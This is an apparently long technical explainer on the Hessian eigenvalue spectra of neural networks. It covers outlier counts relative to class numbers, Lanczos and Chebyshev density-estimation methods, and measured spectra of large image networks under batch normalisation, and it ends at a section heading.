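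On a quadratic loss, the gradient along an eigenvector equals the eigenvalue times the distance from the minimum in that direction. A gradient of 0.0001 means that the weights are 0.001 from the minimum if the eigenvalue is 0.1, but 10 from it if the eigenvalue is 0.00001. A small gradient therefore shows that training has finished along the outlier directions, but gives little information about the bulk.

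A negative eigenvalue marks a saddle only at an exact critical point, not at a point like (0.5, 0.5) in the two-weight model. Negative eigenvalues come only from the residual term, so their sizes give some idea of how large that term is. In the MNIST networks the most negative eigenvalues were about −0.00007, roughly a thousandth of the largest positive ones in absolute value. The residual term was therefore probably too small to shift the outliers much, but it can still determine the sign of the tiny eigenvalues in the bulk.

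Treating the trained weights as a critical point is therefore reasonable for studying the outliers, but not the fine structure of the bulk. The Hessian's near-singularity doesn't depend on this assumption, because Sagun and colleagues found a degenerate Hessian even at random initial weights.

In 2016, Lee and colleagues had proved that gradient descent converges to minima, assuming that the loss has no such degenerate critical points. Sagun and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested this assumption on neural networks, and their spectra suggest that it is false for these networks. Panageas and Piliouras had by then relaxed the assumption to allow critical points that are not isolated, such as those on the curve ab = 1 in the two-weight model.

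### Counting the outliers

Training on two blobs of data produced two outliers, and with ten digit classes the number of outliers did not grow with network size. To test whether the number of outliers equals the number of classes, Sagun and colleagues placed 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters at random in a 100-dimensional space and trained a network to classify each point by cluster. The network had two hidden layers of 30 neurons and one output per cluster, or 4,022 to 5,510 weights in total. The researchers also varied the training method, the nonlinearity and the spread of the clusters.

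An outlier has no sharp definition, so they counted in three ways, each of which starts by sorting the eigenvalues from largest to smallest:

- The gap rule cuts the list at the largest difference between neighbours.
- The ratio rule cuts it where one eigenvalue is the largest multiple of the next.
- The elbow rule looks for the place where the plotted list bends from steep to flat and sets a threshold there.

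The rules can give very different counts. For the made-up eigenvalues 9, 3, 2.5, 2, 0.1 and 0.002, the gap rule counts one outlier because the largest difference is between 9 and 3. The ratio rule counts five because the largest ratio, 50, is between 0.1 and 0.002. Most people looking at a plot would probably count four.

The following rows come from the 2017 paper's table of counts. "GD" is gradient descent on the full training set, and "SGD" is stochastic gradient descent.

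| Network and training | Classes | Gap rule | Ratio rule | Elbow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, GD | 2 | 2 | 3 | none given |
| tanh, GD | 5 | 2 | 17 | none given |
| tanh, GD | 20 | 3 | 4 | none given |
| ReLU, GD | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| ReLU, GD | 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| ReLU, SGD | 10 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| ReLU, SGD | 20 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| ReLU, SGD, wider clusters | 20 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| ReLU, SGD | 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

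Sagun and colleagues treat a count within one of the number of classes as a match. By that standard, the elbow rule matches in 13 of the 15 ReLU runs, the gap rule in 11 and the ratio rule in 7. All three rules match in only five runs. However, the elbow rule requires the most judgement, and its threshold varies from 0.002 to 0.015 between groups of runs.

The match is most convincing with 50 classes, where every rule gives a count between 49 and 51 in all three ReLU settings. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the counts are not precise enough to show whether the number of outliers equals the number of classes or is one lower or one higher, which matters for theories that predict an exact number.

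Of the four tanh networks in the table, only the one with two classes has an outlier count that matches its number of classes. With five classes, the gap rule gives 2 outliers and the ratio rule gives 17. With ten classes, they give 2 and 4. Judging by the table, ReLU networks trained on well-defined clusters usually have about as many outliers as classes, if the counting rule suits the spectrum.

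Later accounts differ in how closely they tie the number of outliers to the number of classes. Sagun, in the 2017 talk *Over-Parametrization in Deep Learning*, spoke of "roughly k" large eigenvalues for k blobs, and *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) describes a gap around the number of classes "in most cases". Papyan, in slides for a 2019 conference, lists "Number of outliers = number of classes" among the slogans about these spectra and traces it to the 2017 paper.

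Counting the outliers remains difficult. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) reports a network with 7,861 weights whose outliers are not sharply separated from the bulk, and estimates from a plot that there are about ten. It also suggests a formula that needs no cut-off between outliers and bulk. If pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the sum of all eigenvalues, the effective number of outliers is 1 / Σ pᵢ². The formula gives ten for ten equal eigenvalues and a bulk at exactly zero, but it gives a number close to one if one eigenvalue dominates the sum, however many others are well separated from the bulk.

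*Hessian Surgery* (2026) estimated the top eigenvalues of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, in a setting where class-based theory predicts nine large outliers and a smaller tenth. Eight eigenvalues were clearly outliers, between 20.5 and 828.6, while the median of the bulk was 0.0134. The ninth was close to zero, and the researchers treated it as borderline.

### Architecture for the bulk, data for the outliers

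Sagun, Bottou and LeCun concluded from the 2016 results that the bulk depends on the architecture and the outliers on the data. The 2017 paper restates this as two conjectures. The first is that adding weights while the data stay fixed only scales the bulk. The second is that changing the data while the number of weights stays fixed, for instance by adding clusters or making them harder to separate, only affects the outliers.

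Sagun and colleagues tested the role of data most clearly with a single neuron trained by logistic regression. As with the linear neuron of 1990, the Gauss-Newton term is the whole Hessian. When all the inputs came from one blob, the eigenvalues followed the Marchenko-Pastur law. With two blobs, most eigenvalues lay close to zero and one was far larger. When there were as many weights as examples, that outlier was 454.4 and the bulk lay below about 0.5. The neuron was the same in both cases, so the second blob must have caused the outlier.

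Sagun and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why the number of outliers in larger networks roughly matches the number of classes. Examples from the same cluster should have roughly aligned gradients, so k clusters would give the Gauss-Newton term about k strong directions. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) confirmed much of this by tracing the outliers to the class averages of the gradients.

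These experiments mostly change one factor and hold the others fixed, so a change in the spectrum has a known cause. The cluster experiment is an exception. Going from 2 to 50 clusters also adds 48 outputs and 1,488 weights, so the experiment can't show whether the number of outliers depends on the number of groups in the inputs or the number of outputs. In Arjevani's regression experiment, a network with a single output is trained to reproduce a simple function of random inputs, and there are no classes. Outliers still appear, and their number is of the same order as the number of input dimensions. The number of classes is therefore not the only thing that can determine how many outliers there are.

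The nonlinearity and the training method also affect the spectrum. The tanh and ReLU runs used the same kind of data, but their counts differed. In the 2017 talk, Sagun compared the spectra after training with small and large batches, and the larger batches led to larger outliers, up to about 20. Sagun and colleagues argued that both runs in such a comparison need the same learning rate and a similar number of steps, because a run with large batches takes fewer steps in each pass through the data. They also argued from a separate experiment that small and large batches lead to the same basin.

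Depth can separate eigenvalues too. Deng and colleagues studied linear networks whose inputs vary equally in every direction, which rules out the usual explanation based on the data. They proved that the nonzero eigenvalues still form two groups, and that when training starts from uniform weights, the eigenvalues in the upper group are larger by a factor equal to the number of layers. This effect is modest, since seven layers give a factor of seven, while the smallest clear outlier of ResNet-50 is about 1,500 times the median of its bulk. The upper group also contains many eigenvalues, r² for a target matrix of rank r.

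Results for linear networks also give some support to the conjecture's claim about data. In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) derived the eigenvalues for linear networks of any width and depth. For classification with squared error, they found that the sharpness of the solution depends directly on the share of examples in the largest class.

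These experiments give good support to a weaker version of the conjecture, that widening a network of a given type mostly adds eigenvalues near zero and changing the structure of the data mostly changes the large ones. The literal version is too strong, because the nonlinearity, batch size and depth all affect the outliers.

The evidence for these findings is limited. The claim about the number of classes comes from artificial clusters, which are far more regular than photographs or text. The digit experiments always had ten classes and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. The largest network had 55,660 weights, so its Hessian has about 3.1 billion entries. Papyan's 2019 slides gave the size of the Hessian for a typical deep network of the time as 30 million by 30 million, or 900 trillion entries.

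## Why only small networks were measured, and how the limit was lifted

Sagun and colleagues computed the Hessian's eigenvalues by building the whole matrix, which is feasible for networks with thousands of weights but not millions. From 2018, researchers estimated the spectral density of much larger networks without building the matrix, using a method that dates back to 1970s physics. This method loses some detail, mainly about how many outliers there are and which eigenvalues are exactly zero.

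### The cost of the full matrix

The Hessian of a network with M weights has M² entries, each normally stored in 8 bytes for eigenvalue computations. The time to compute all the eigenvalues grows as M³, so doubling the number of weights makes the computation take eight times as long.

| Network | Weights | Memory for the Hessian | Time for all eigenvalues, relative to 5,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
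| Cluster networks of 2017 | about 5,000 | 200 MB | 1 |
| MNIST network with 20 hidden neurons | 15,910 | 2 GB | 32 |
| Largest MNIST network of 2017 | 55,660 | 25 GB | 1,400 |
| VGG11, an image network | 28 million | 6 million GB (6 petabytes) | 180 billion |

If the smallest of these matrices took one second, VGG11's would take more than 5,000 years. Storing each entry in 4 bytes would reduce VGG11's memory requirement to about 3 petabytes, which is still far too much.

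Building the matrix also takes a lot of computation, because each column requires one Hessian-vector product. VGG11 would need 28 million products, each taking about as much computation as two gradients over the training set. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, trained VGG11 for 350 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Building its Hessian would take about as much computation as 160,000 such training runs.

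### Products without the matrix

Researchers in the early 1990s already knew that the Hessian's size was a problem. Bishop's 1992 paper *Exact Calculation of the Hessian Matrix for the Multilayer Perceptron* gives an algorithm that computes every entry exactly, but the entries still have to be stored. LeCun and colleagues called computing or even storing the full matrix "often prohibitively expensive" for networks with several thousand weights.

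One way to avoid computing the full Hessian H was to approximate Hv, its product with a vector v, from the difference between two gradients. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, pointed out that this approximation is sensitive to r, the small distance between the weights at which the two gradients are computed. If r is too large, the approximation is poor, and if r is too small, subtracting two nearly identical vectors loses most of the digits.

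Pearlmutter avoided the subtraction by using the exact derivative:

Hv = d/dr ∇L(w + rv), evaluated at r = 0

He differentiated each equation in the gradient calculation along v, which gives the rate at which each quantity in the calculation changes as the weights move in that direction.

The two-weight model f = ab shows how this works. Its gradient calculation first finds the error e = ab − 1 and then the gradient (be, ae). If a changes at rate p and b at rate q, the error changes at rate e′ = pb + qa. The product rule then gives

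Hv = (qe + be′, pe + ae′)

At a = b = 1, the error e is zero and e′ = p + q, so Hv = (p + q, p + q). For v = (1, 1) this is (2, 2), and for v = (1, −1) it is (0, 0). These products match the eigenvalues 2 and 0 found earlier, and computing them did not require writing out H.

The calculation handles about twice as many quantities as the gradient alone, so the amount of computation stays proportional to M rather than M². Pearlmutter credits Werbos with an equivalent algorithm from 1988. Møller derived one independently in *Exact Calculation of the Product of the Hessian Matrix of Feed-Forward Network* (1993).

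With Hessian-vector products, power iteration takes little compute, but it gives only the largest eigenvalue. LeCun and colleagues described how to find the K largest by updating K vectors together and keeping them perpendicular to each other. Finding all M eigenvalues this way would require storing M vectors of M numbers each, which takes as much memory as the full Hessian.

Power iteration also slows down when eigenvalues are close together, as they are in the bulk. If two eigenvalues are 0.0100 and 0.0099, it takes about 230 multiplications for the component along the first eigenvector to grow tenfold relative to the component along the second.

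### Densities from random vectors

Physicists and chemists had met the same difficulty. The energy levels of a material are the eigenvalues of a very large matrix, and many of the material's properties depend only on the "density of states", which is how many levels lie near each energy. In *Approximating spectral densities of large matrices*, Lin, Saad and Yang (2013) describe research on the density of states as extremely active in the 1970s and 1980s. Haydock, Heine and Kelly proposed one of the main methods for computing it in 1972.

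These methods estimate how the eigenvalues are distributed without computing each one. The version later applied to neural networks samples the spectrum using a random vector v, whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution and then scaled so that v has length one. This vector has components c₁, …, c_M along the eigenvectors of H. Because the direction of v is random, each cⱼ² is 1/M on average.

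For any function g, let g(H) be the matrix that has the same eigenvectors as H but eigenvalues g(λⱼ). Then

vᵀ g(H) v = Σⱼ cⱼ² g(λⱼ)

and the average of this over random vectors is (1/M) Σⱼ g(λⱼ). If g is a narrow bell curve centred at t, that average is the height of the blurred spectral density at t. The remaining task is to compute vᵀg(H)v from Hessian-vector products alone.

### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

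Ghorbani and colleagues and Papyan both did this with an algorithm that Cornelius Lanczos published in 1950. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length one. Call it q₁.
2. Multiply q₁ by H. The component of the result along q₁ is a number α₁. Subtract that component, call the length of the remainder β₁, and scale the remainder to length one to get q₂. Multiply q₂ by H, subtract the components along q₂ and q₁, and continue in the same way for m products.
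3. Put the numbers α₁, …, αₘ on the diagonal of a small m × m matrix T, and the numbers β₁, …, βₘ₋₁ on both sides of the diagonal. All the other entries are zero, so T is tridiagonal.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T. Each eigenvalue is a node, a point where the estimate places some of the density. The square of the first component of its eigenvector is the share of the density at that node, and the shares add up to one. (Numerical analysts call these shares weights, a word this text keeps for the weights of the network.)
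5. Replace each node by a bell curve with an area equal to its share, and add up the curves.
6. Repeat with new random vectors and average the results.

For m = 90, step 4 only computes the eigenvalues of a 90 × 90 matrix, which takes a fraction of a second. Almost all the time goes into the Hessian-vector products.

The estimate is accurate because the nodes and shares computed from T give vᵀg(H)v exactly when g is a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or less. With 90 steps, this covers every polynomial up to degree 179. A polynomial of high enough degree closely approximates a bell curve, so the error shrinks exponentially as m grows. It shrinks more slowly for narrower bell curves, which need polynomials of higher degree.

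### A worked example with one outlier

Take a Hessian for 1,000 weights with one eigenvalue of 10 and 999 eigenvalues of zero. Let u be the unit eigenvector of the outlier. The random start vector is

q₁ = c u + s z

where z is a unit vector perpendicular to u and c² + s² = 1. On average c² is 1/1,000, so suppose that it is exactly 0.001.

Multiplying by H removes z and stretches u by a factor of 10, so Hq₁ = 10c u. The component of Hq₁ along q₁ is α₁ = 10c² = 0.01. Subtracting it leaves a vector of length β₁ = 10cs ≈ 0.316 in the direction q₂ = s u − c z. Multiplying q₂ by H gives Hq₂ = 10s u, whose component along q₂ is α₂ = 10s² = 9.99. The small matrix T has rows (0.01, 0.316) and (0.316, 9.99).

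The eigenvalues of T are 10 and 0, exactly those of the large matrix. The eigenvector for 10 is (c, s), so the outlier's share is c² = 0.001 and the share at zero is 0.999. The remainder after the second step is zero, so two matrix-vector products are enough.

Almost any start vector would give nodes of 10 and 0, but the shares vary from one vector to the next. About a quarter of start vectors give the outlier a share below 0.0001, less than a tenth of the correct value, and about one in six give it more than twice the correct value. Averaging over ten start vectors still leaves a typical error of about 45 per cent in the share, and it takes about 200 to bring the error down to 10 per cent.

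### What the density leaves out

In this example, the outlier's peak is about a thousandth as high as the one at zero, so it shows up only on a logarithmic vertical axis.

The density is a poor way to count outliers. If the example had three eigenvalues of 10, Lanczos quadrature would still return only the nodes 10 and 0. The share at 10 would average 0.003, but a single eigenvalue of 10 would give a share at least that large for about one start vector in twelve. Outliers with clearly different values get separate nodes, so their positions are much more reliable than the heights of their peaks.

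The blur also hides the difference between zero and tiny eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues used a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so an eigenvalue of 0.0001 looks the same as one of exactly zero. A logarithmic axis makes the bulk look wider, because it shows the far edges of the bell curve. Even if every eigenvalue in the bulk were exactly zero, the curve would fall to a ten-millionth of its peak only at about 0.018 on either side, so the plot would show a bulk with visible width.

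Lin and colleagues explain that some loss of resolution is unavoidable, because a density with perfect resolution would amount to a list of all the eigenvalues, which these methods are meant to avoid computing. The blur should therefore be only as narrow as the question requires.

Papyan improved the resolution near zero by estimating the density of the logarithm of the eigenvalues' absolute values. This spreads out the small eigenvalues, but it takes many more steps (he used 2,048 instead of 128). The logarithm of zero is undefined, so he first added a small constant. In one set of measurements the constant was 0.00001, and eigenvalues much smaller than that formed a bump at that value, so exact zeros still could not be distinguished from very small values.

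### Two implementations

Papyan (November 2018) and Ghorbani and colleagues (January 2019) both used the Lanczos algorithm and found a bulk and outliers in networks with millions of weights. Their methods differ mainly in how they handle rounding errors.

In exact arithmetic, the vectors q₁, q₂, … are all perpendicular. On a computer, rounding errors gradually make them less perpendicular. Once the algorithm has found an outlier, a tiny leftover component along its eigenvector grows again with each multiplication by H, and T gets a second eigenvalue almost equal to the first. Numerical analysts call such copies "ghost" eigenvalues.

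| | Ghorbani and colleagues | Papyan |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per start vector | 90 | 128 |
| Rounding errors | each new vector made perpendicular to all earlier ones | left uncorrected |
| Vectors in memory | 90 | 3 |
| Memory for 28 million weights, at 4 bytes a number | 10 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Hardware | 10 GPUs for CIFAR-10 | 1 GPU |
| Top eigenvalues | part of the density | computed separately if needed |

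Ghorbani and colleagues removed ghosts by full reorthogonalisation, which means subtracting each new vector's components along all the earlier ones. They tested the method on the MNIST network with 15,910 weights, which is small enough for an exact calculation. For a given start vector, 80 steps reproduced the blurred density to 14 decimal places. With 90 steps and ten start vectors, the total area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012, compared with an area of one under each curve. Nearly all of this error must come from the randomness of the start vectors, because 90 steps leave almost no other error.

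An error of 0.0012 is small for the bulk but is weak evidence about the outliers. If the network has about ten outliers, they hold only 0.0006 of the area, and an estimate that moved all of them into the bulk would have an error of about 0.0013. A separate plot of the eigenvalues above 0.4 gives better evidence, since the estimated peaks there agree with the exact ones.

Larger networks took much longer. On ten GPUs, 90 steps took about an hour for a CIFAR-10 network and about 20 hours for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with a single start vector. That is roughly half the time needed to train ResNet-18. Inception V3, with 27 million weights, took about three days. Ghorbani and colleagues also had to remove every source of randomness from the calculation, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Otherwise each product would use a slightly different Hessian, and the results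 would not correspond to any single matrix.

Papyan left out reorthogonalisation, so he only had to keep the previous, current and next vectors. The only problem he reported was ghosts, which are repeated copies of an outlier. The copies divide the outlier's share between them, so the blurred density hardly changes, but someone who counts nodes could count the same outlier twice. On a random 2,000 × 2,000 matrix with three planted outliers, his estimate, averaged over ten start vectors, matched the exact spectrum well.

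Papyan estimated that the method of Ghorbani and colleagues takes 90 times as long as his and needs 90 times the memory of a single vector. The time estimate is too high. For m steps, M parameters and N training examples, reorthogonalisation takes on the order of m²M operations and the Hessian-vector products on the order of mNM. With 90 steps and 50,000 examples, reorthogonalisation adds less than one per cent. Leaving it out mainly saves memory, which allowed Papyan to use one GPU.

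Papyan located the outliers precisely by running power iteration on C vectors at once, where C is the number of classes, and making them perpendicular to each other after every round. He then subtracted the eigenvalues he had found from the Hessian and ran the Lanczos algorithm on the rest. This gave a sharper picture of the bulk, because the remaining eigenvalues cover a much narrower range. With ten classes and 128 rounds, the power iteration takes 1,280 Hessian-vector products, ten times as many as the density estimate.

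The procedure always extracts C eigenvalues and plots them separately, whether or not the network has C outliers. Only a gap between these eigenvalues and the bulk is evidence about the number of outliers.

### The Chebyshev method

The main alternative is the kernel polynomial method, which builds the density from Chebyshev polynomials. These are a standard family of polynomials that oscillate between −1 and 1. Each one follows from the two before it:

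Tₖ(x) = 2x Tₖ₋₁(x) − Tₖ₋₂(x)

A computer can apply Chebyshev polynomials of the Hessian to a random vector with one Hessian-vector product per degree. It stores only the last few vectors and does not need the small matrix T used in the Lanczos method. However, the eigenvalues must first be scaled to lie between −1 and 1, which requires an estimate of the largest and smallest.

Experts disagreed about which method was better for estimating densities. In a 2006 review, *The Kernel Polynomial Method*, Weiße and colleagues recommended Lanczos for the extreme eigenvalues but the Chebyshev method for densities. Lin and colleagues compared the methods on several matrices and found Lanczos the most accurate. On a matrix from fluid dynamics with a smooth density, Lanczos needed 50 steps to reach an accuracy that took the Chebyshev method more than 110. The difference was larger for a matrix describing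 a polyethylene molecule, whose spectrum has sharp peaks and a wide gap. There the Chebyshev estimate oscillated over the entire range, and damping, the usual remedy, smeared out the peaks.

A trained network's Hessian also has a sharp peak and wide gaps, which suggests that Lanczos should suit it better. Ghorbani and colleagues confirmed this on their 15,910-weight network. With a polynomial of degree 90, which takes as much computation as 90 Lanczos steps, the Chebyshev estimate hid almost all the detail of the spectrum. Even degree 500 did not approximate their narrow bell curve well. The network's eigenvalues extend to about 10, so the oscillations of a degree-90 polynomial are about 0.1 apart on average, while the bell curve is only 0.003 wide. Lanczos avoids this problem because it places its nodes according to where the eigenvalues are. Papyan also tried both methods and found the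 Chebyshev one "temperamental and problematic".

The comparison is less decisive when the products are noisy because each uses only a small batch of examples. *Estimating the Spectral Density of Large Implicit Matrices* (Adams, Pennington and colleagues, 2018) presents a Chebyshev method designed for this case. The method chooses the polynomial's degree at random and uses an independent batch for every multiplication, which makes the estimate correct on average. However, the estimate's variance can grow very quickly with the degree.

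Chen (2023) combines the two approaches in *A spectrum adaptive kernel polynomial method*. He first runs the Lanczos algorithm without reorthogonalisation, then constructs the Chebyshev estimate from its output, so the range of the eigenvalues does not have to be known in advance. His theoretical results justify leaving out reorthogonalisation despite rounding errors, which supports Papyan's choice.

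### Why it took until 2018

In 1993, Pearlmutter pointed out that his Hessian-vector product could be used to estimate the whole spectrum of a neural network's Hessian, with an algorithm John Skilling had published in 1989. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies a random vector by a matrix and recovers the shape of the matrix's spectrum from the results. No one published such an estimate for a network with millions of weights until 25 years later.

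Limited computing power explains part of the delay. Three days on a cluster of GPUs for one start vector would have been infeasible in the 1990s, and networks of that size were not yet common. But it can't explain why nobody used the method on smaller networks. LeCun and colleagues needed at least 1,279 gradients over their 300 images to build their 1,278-weight Hessian from differences of gradients, while ninety Lanczos steps would have needed about 180.

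A more likely reason is that few people wanted the density. Researchers in the 1990s studied the Hessian mainly to speed up training. The step size depends only on the largest eigenvalue, which they could already compute with power iteration. Researchers became interested in the rest of the spectrum after Sagun and colleagues published their results in 2016 and 2017. Papyan wrote that it was highly unclear whether the patterns in networks with thousands of weights would also occur in modern ones, and presented his measurements as an answer.

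The methods were also published outside machine learning. Papyan based his approach on a survey by Lin and colleagues, which appeared in a mathematics journal in 2016 and also lists the physics papers. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote that they were introducing to machine learning an algorithm that numerical analysts had known for decades. They thought it was mathematically complex enough to need a step-by-step explanation.

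In February 2018, Adams and colleagues came close to measuring the Hessian spectrum of a large trained network. They named the Hessians of machine learning as a motivation and used random matrices as simplified models of them. But they tested their estimator only on matrices with known spectra, including one from a graph with about 1.35 million nodes, and did not apply it to a trained network.

None of these researchers discussed the reasons for the delay, so this explanation is an inference from what they wrote and when they wrote it. The evidence for a lack of interest and a separate literature is stronger than the evidence for a lack of computing power, at least for networks of moderate size.

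### Current software and larger models

Several packages now make these estimates routine. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) estimates the top eigenvalues, the sum of all the eigenvalues and, by stochastic Lanczos quadrature, the full density. *GradVis* (2019) combines Lanczos quadrature, with full reorthogonalisation as in the work of Ghorbani and colleagues, with plots of the loss along the path of training. HessFormer (Granziol and colleagues, 2025) extended Lanczos quadrature to language models with 10 to 70 billion weights.

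Models of this size don't fit on one GPU, so training software splits their weights across many. An ordinary Hessian-vector product would require bringing the weights back together. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev went back to approximating the product from the difference of two gradients, which each GPU can compute on its own part of the weights. For a model with 32 billion weights on eight GPUs, their method took 22 seconds, compared with 90 for HessFormer.

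This brings back the problem that Pearlmutter described. Granziol and Juarev tested several distances between the two points where the gradient is computed, using a language model with 160 million weights. At distances between 0.0001 and 0.001, the spectrum had isolated outliers. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the outliers disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a poor choice of distance can hide them.

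The largest model they measured has 120 billion weights. Storing 90 vectors for it would take about 43 terabytes, so they kept only the few that the algorithm needs and skipped reorthogonalisation. They ran ten Lanczos steps at a distance of 0.0001. Each start vector therefore gave at most ten nodes, enough to locate the most extreme eigenvalues approximately but too few to show much of the shape of the bulk.

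## Measured spectra of large networks

Papyan in 2018 and Ghorbani and colleagues in 2019 measured the first spectra of networks with millions of weights. They confirmed the main finding from small networks, that nearly all the eigenvalues lie close to zero and a few lie far above it. But on ImageNet the negative eigenvalues add up to almost as much in magnitude as the positive ones, and the size of the outliers depends on whether the network uses batch normalisation. Spectra of language models came later and are much rougher.

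### Image classifiers

Papyan trained VGG11, a network with 28 million weights, on several image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. He tried 100 initial learning rates for each dataset and kept the one that gave the lowest test error. He left out the usual random flips and crops, so the network trained on exactly the images used to compute the Hessian.

The spectra had a large concentration at zero and a clear set of outliers. Papyan thought the number of outliers was "arguably" the number of classes, and he attributed the concentration at zero to the network having far more weights than images. The counting bound supports this explanation. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the Gauss-Newton term has at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 98 per cent are zero. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, at least 82 per cent are zero.

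He also computed a Hessian from 10,000 test images, using the same trained weights. It also had a bulk and outliers, so the pattern does not depend on the network having fitted the images used to compute the Hessian. The two Hessians differed clearly in scale, although both are averages over images. One reason to expect this is that, under cross-entropy, confidently and correctly classified images add little curvature, as in the blob experiments. The training set has a larger share of such images, so the test Hessian should have the larger Gauss-Newton term. Some training Hessians still had negative eigenvalues after hundreds of passes through the data.

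Ghorbani and colleagues measured the Hessian spectra of ResNet-32, which has 460,000 weights, and a version of VGG-11 with over 10 million, both trained on CIFAR-10. Their main network on ImageNet was ResNet-18, with over 11 million weights. After the first steps of training, more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues were close to zero. In ResNet-32, that leaves at most 46 eigenvalues that were not.

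The number of training images explains little of the bulk in these networks. On CIFAR-10, the Gauss-Newton term can have at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, and ResNet-32 has about 460,000 weights, so the bound guarantees zeros for only about two per cent of the term's eigenvalues. On ImageNet, the bound doesn't guarantee any zeros.

### Negative eigenvalues on ImageNet

In the small networks studied in 2017, the negative eigenvalues at the end of training were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the large positive ones. Ghorbani and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. They compared the negative and positive eigenvalues by summing their absolute values (the L1 energy) and their squares (the L2 energy). Squaring gives more weight to the eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value.

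| Data | Measure | Negative eigenvalues | Positive eigenvalues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | L1 energy | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | L2 energy | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 energy | 0.025 | 0.179 | 0.14 |

They suspected that the earlier result was an artefact of tiny datasets. A network can reach zero classification loss on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is presumably a global minimum, but even a much larger network would not do so on ImageNet. Their ResNet-18 classified 71.9 per cent of the ImageNet validation images correctly.

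This explanation is consistent with the split of the Hessian into two terms. Only the residual term can produce negative eigenvalues, and it can stay large while the network still fits many examples badly.

The split may also explain why the two L1 totals are nearly equal. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and the diagonal entries of the residual term are weighted sums of the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to single weights. In a ReLU network without normalisation, the output is a piecewise linear function of any single weight, so these second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The residual term's positive and negative eigenvalues then cancel exactly, as ab − 1 and −(ab − 1) do in the two-weight model. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which breaks this cancellation. But Papyan found that the residual term had a nearly symmetric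 spectrum in a VGG11 with batch normalisation, so an approximate balance is plausible in ResNet-18 too.

The evidence for this explanation is still weak, because the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 runs differed in network, image size and training schedule as well as in how well the network fitted the data. On CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues also used label smoothing, which slightly softens the target probabilities so that the loss has a minimum at finite weights. A cleaner test would be to train one network on larger and larger subsets of ImageNet until it could no longer fit them.

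### Batch normalisation and the outliers

For each batch of training examples, batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from a layer's values and divides by the batch standard deviation. Networks with it usually train faster, but researchers have long disagreed about why.

Ghorbani and colleagues noticed that the outliers lay extremely far from the bulk in VGG networks, which had no batch normalisation, and less far in ResNets, which did. They then added batch normalisation to the VGG networks and removed it from the ResNets. In ResNet-32 and VGG on CIFAR-10, and in ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the outliers were much larger relative to the bulk without batch normalisation at various points in training. They disagreed with Sagun and colleagues about the outliers, finding that about as many outliers as classes appear in some large networks, but that whether they stand out depends heavily on batch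 normalisation.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared ratios of eigenvalues because the absolute size of an eigenvalue means little in a network with batch normalisation. Halving the weights that feed into a normalised layer leaves the output unchanged, since the normalisation undoes the change of scale. But a step of a given length is then twice as large relative to the weights, so the curvature along those weights is four times as large. They therefore divided the largest eigenvalue by the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes. This ratio is much greater than one when there are K − 1 outliers. In ResNet-32, it stayed significantly higher throughout training without batch normalisation than with it.

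#### Why outliers might slow training

They gave two reasons why outliers should slow training. One is the step-size limit described earlier, which slows progress along directions with small eigenvalues. This would not matter if those directions contributed little to the loss, but in a converged ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, the hundreds of thousands of tiny eigenvalues in a small interval around zero together made up almost half the L1 energy.

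The other reason concerns noise in the gradients, each of which is computed from a small batch of examples. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed this noise for a quadratic loss whose minimum shifts randomly at every step. Late in training, the average squared movement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is roughly proportional to (λ/λmax)² times the noise in that direction. With equal noise, a direction whose eigenvalue is one per cent of the largest has about 0.01 per cent as much squared movement as the top direction.

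ResNet-32 behaved similarly. Without batch normalisation, almost 99 per cent of the gradients' energy lay in a few directions, which mostly coincided with the Hessian's outlier directions. The gradient was almost perpendicular to the direction from the current weights to the final ones, so most steps hardly moved the network towards them. With batch normalisation, the gradients were less concentrated and pointed more towards the final weights.

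#### The experiment with full-batch statistics

Batch normalisation loses its benefit, and training becomes slow and unstable, if the mean and standard deviation come from the whole dataset instead of the current batch. Ghorbani and colleagues predicted that if batch normalisation works by suppressing outliers, as they had hypothesised, the outliers should return in this version.

In one experiment, ResNet-32 was trained on CIFAR-10 twice, once with mini-batch statistics for batch normalization and once with full-batch statistics. After 6,000 steps, the network with full-batch statistics had strong outliers in its Hessian spectrum, and it trained much more slowly. The largest eigenvalue, or sharpness, was about the same in both networks throughout training, so it could not explain the difference in speed on its own, but the distance between the outliers and the bulk could.

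This is better evidence than a comparison with and without batch normalisation, because both networks have the same layers, but it is not conclusive. Full-batch training needed a learning rate 100 times smaller and at least 400 initial steps with a learning rate of zero. If the other network trained at the normal rate, the smaller steps alone would have slowed training and might also have changed the spectrum. The researchers ran this comparison on only one architecture, and could not train Inception V3 this way without a learning rate of 0.000001.

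#### Later measurements with PyHessian

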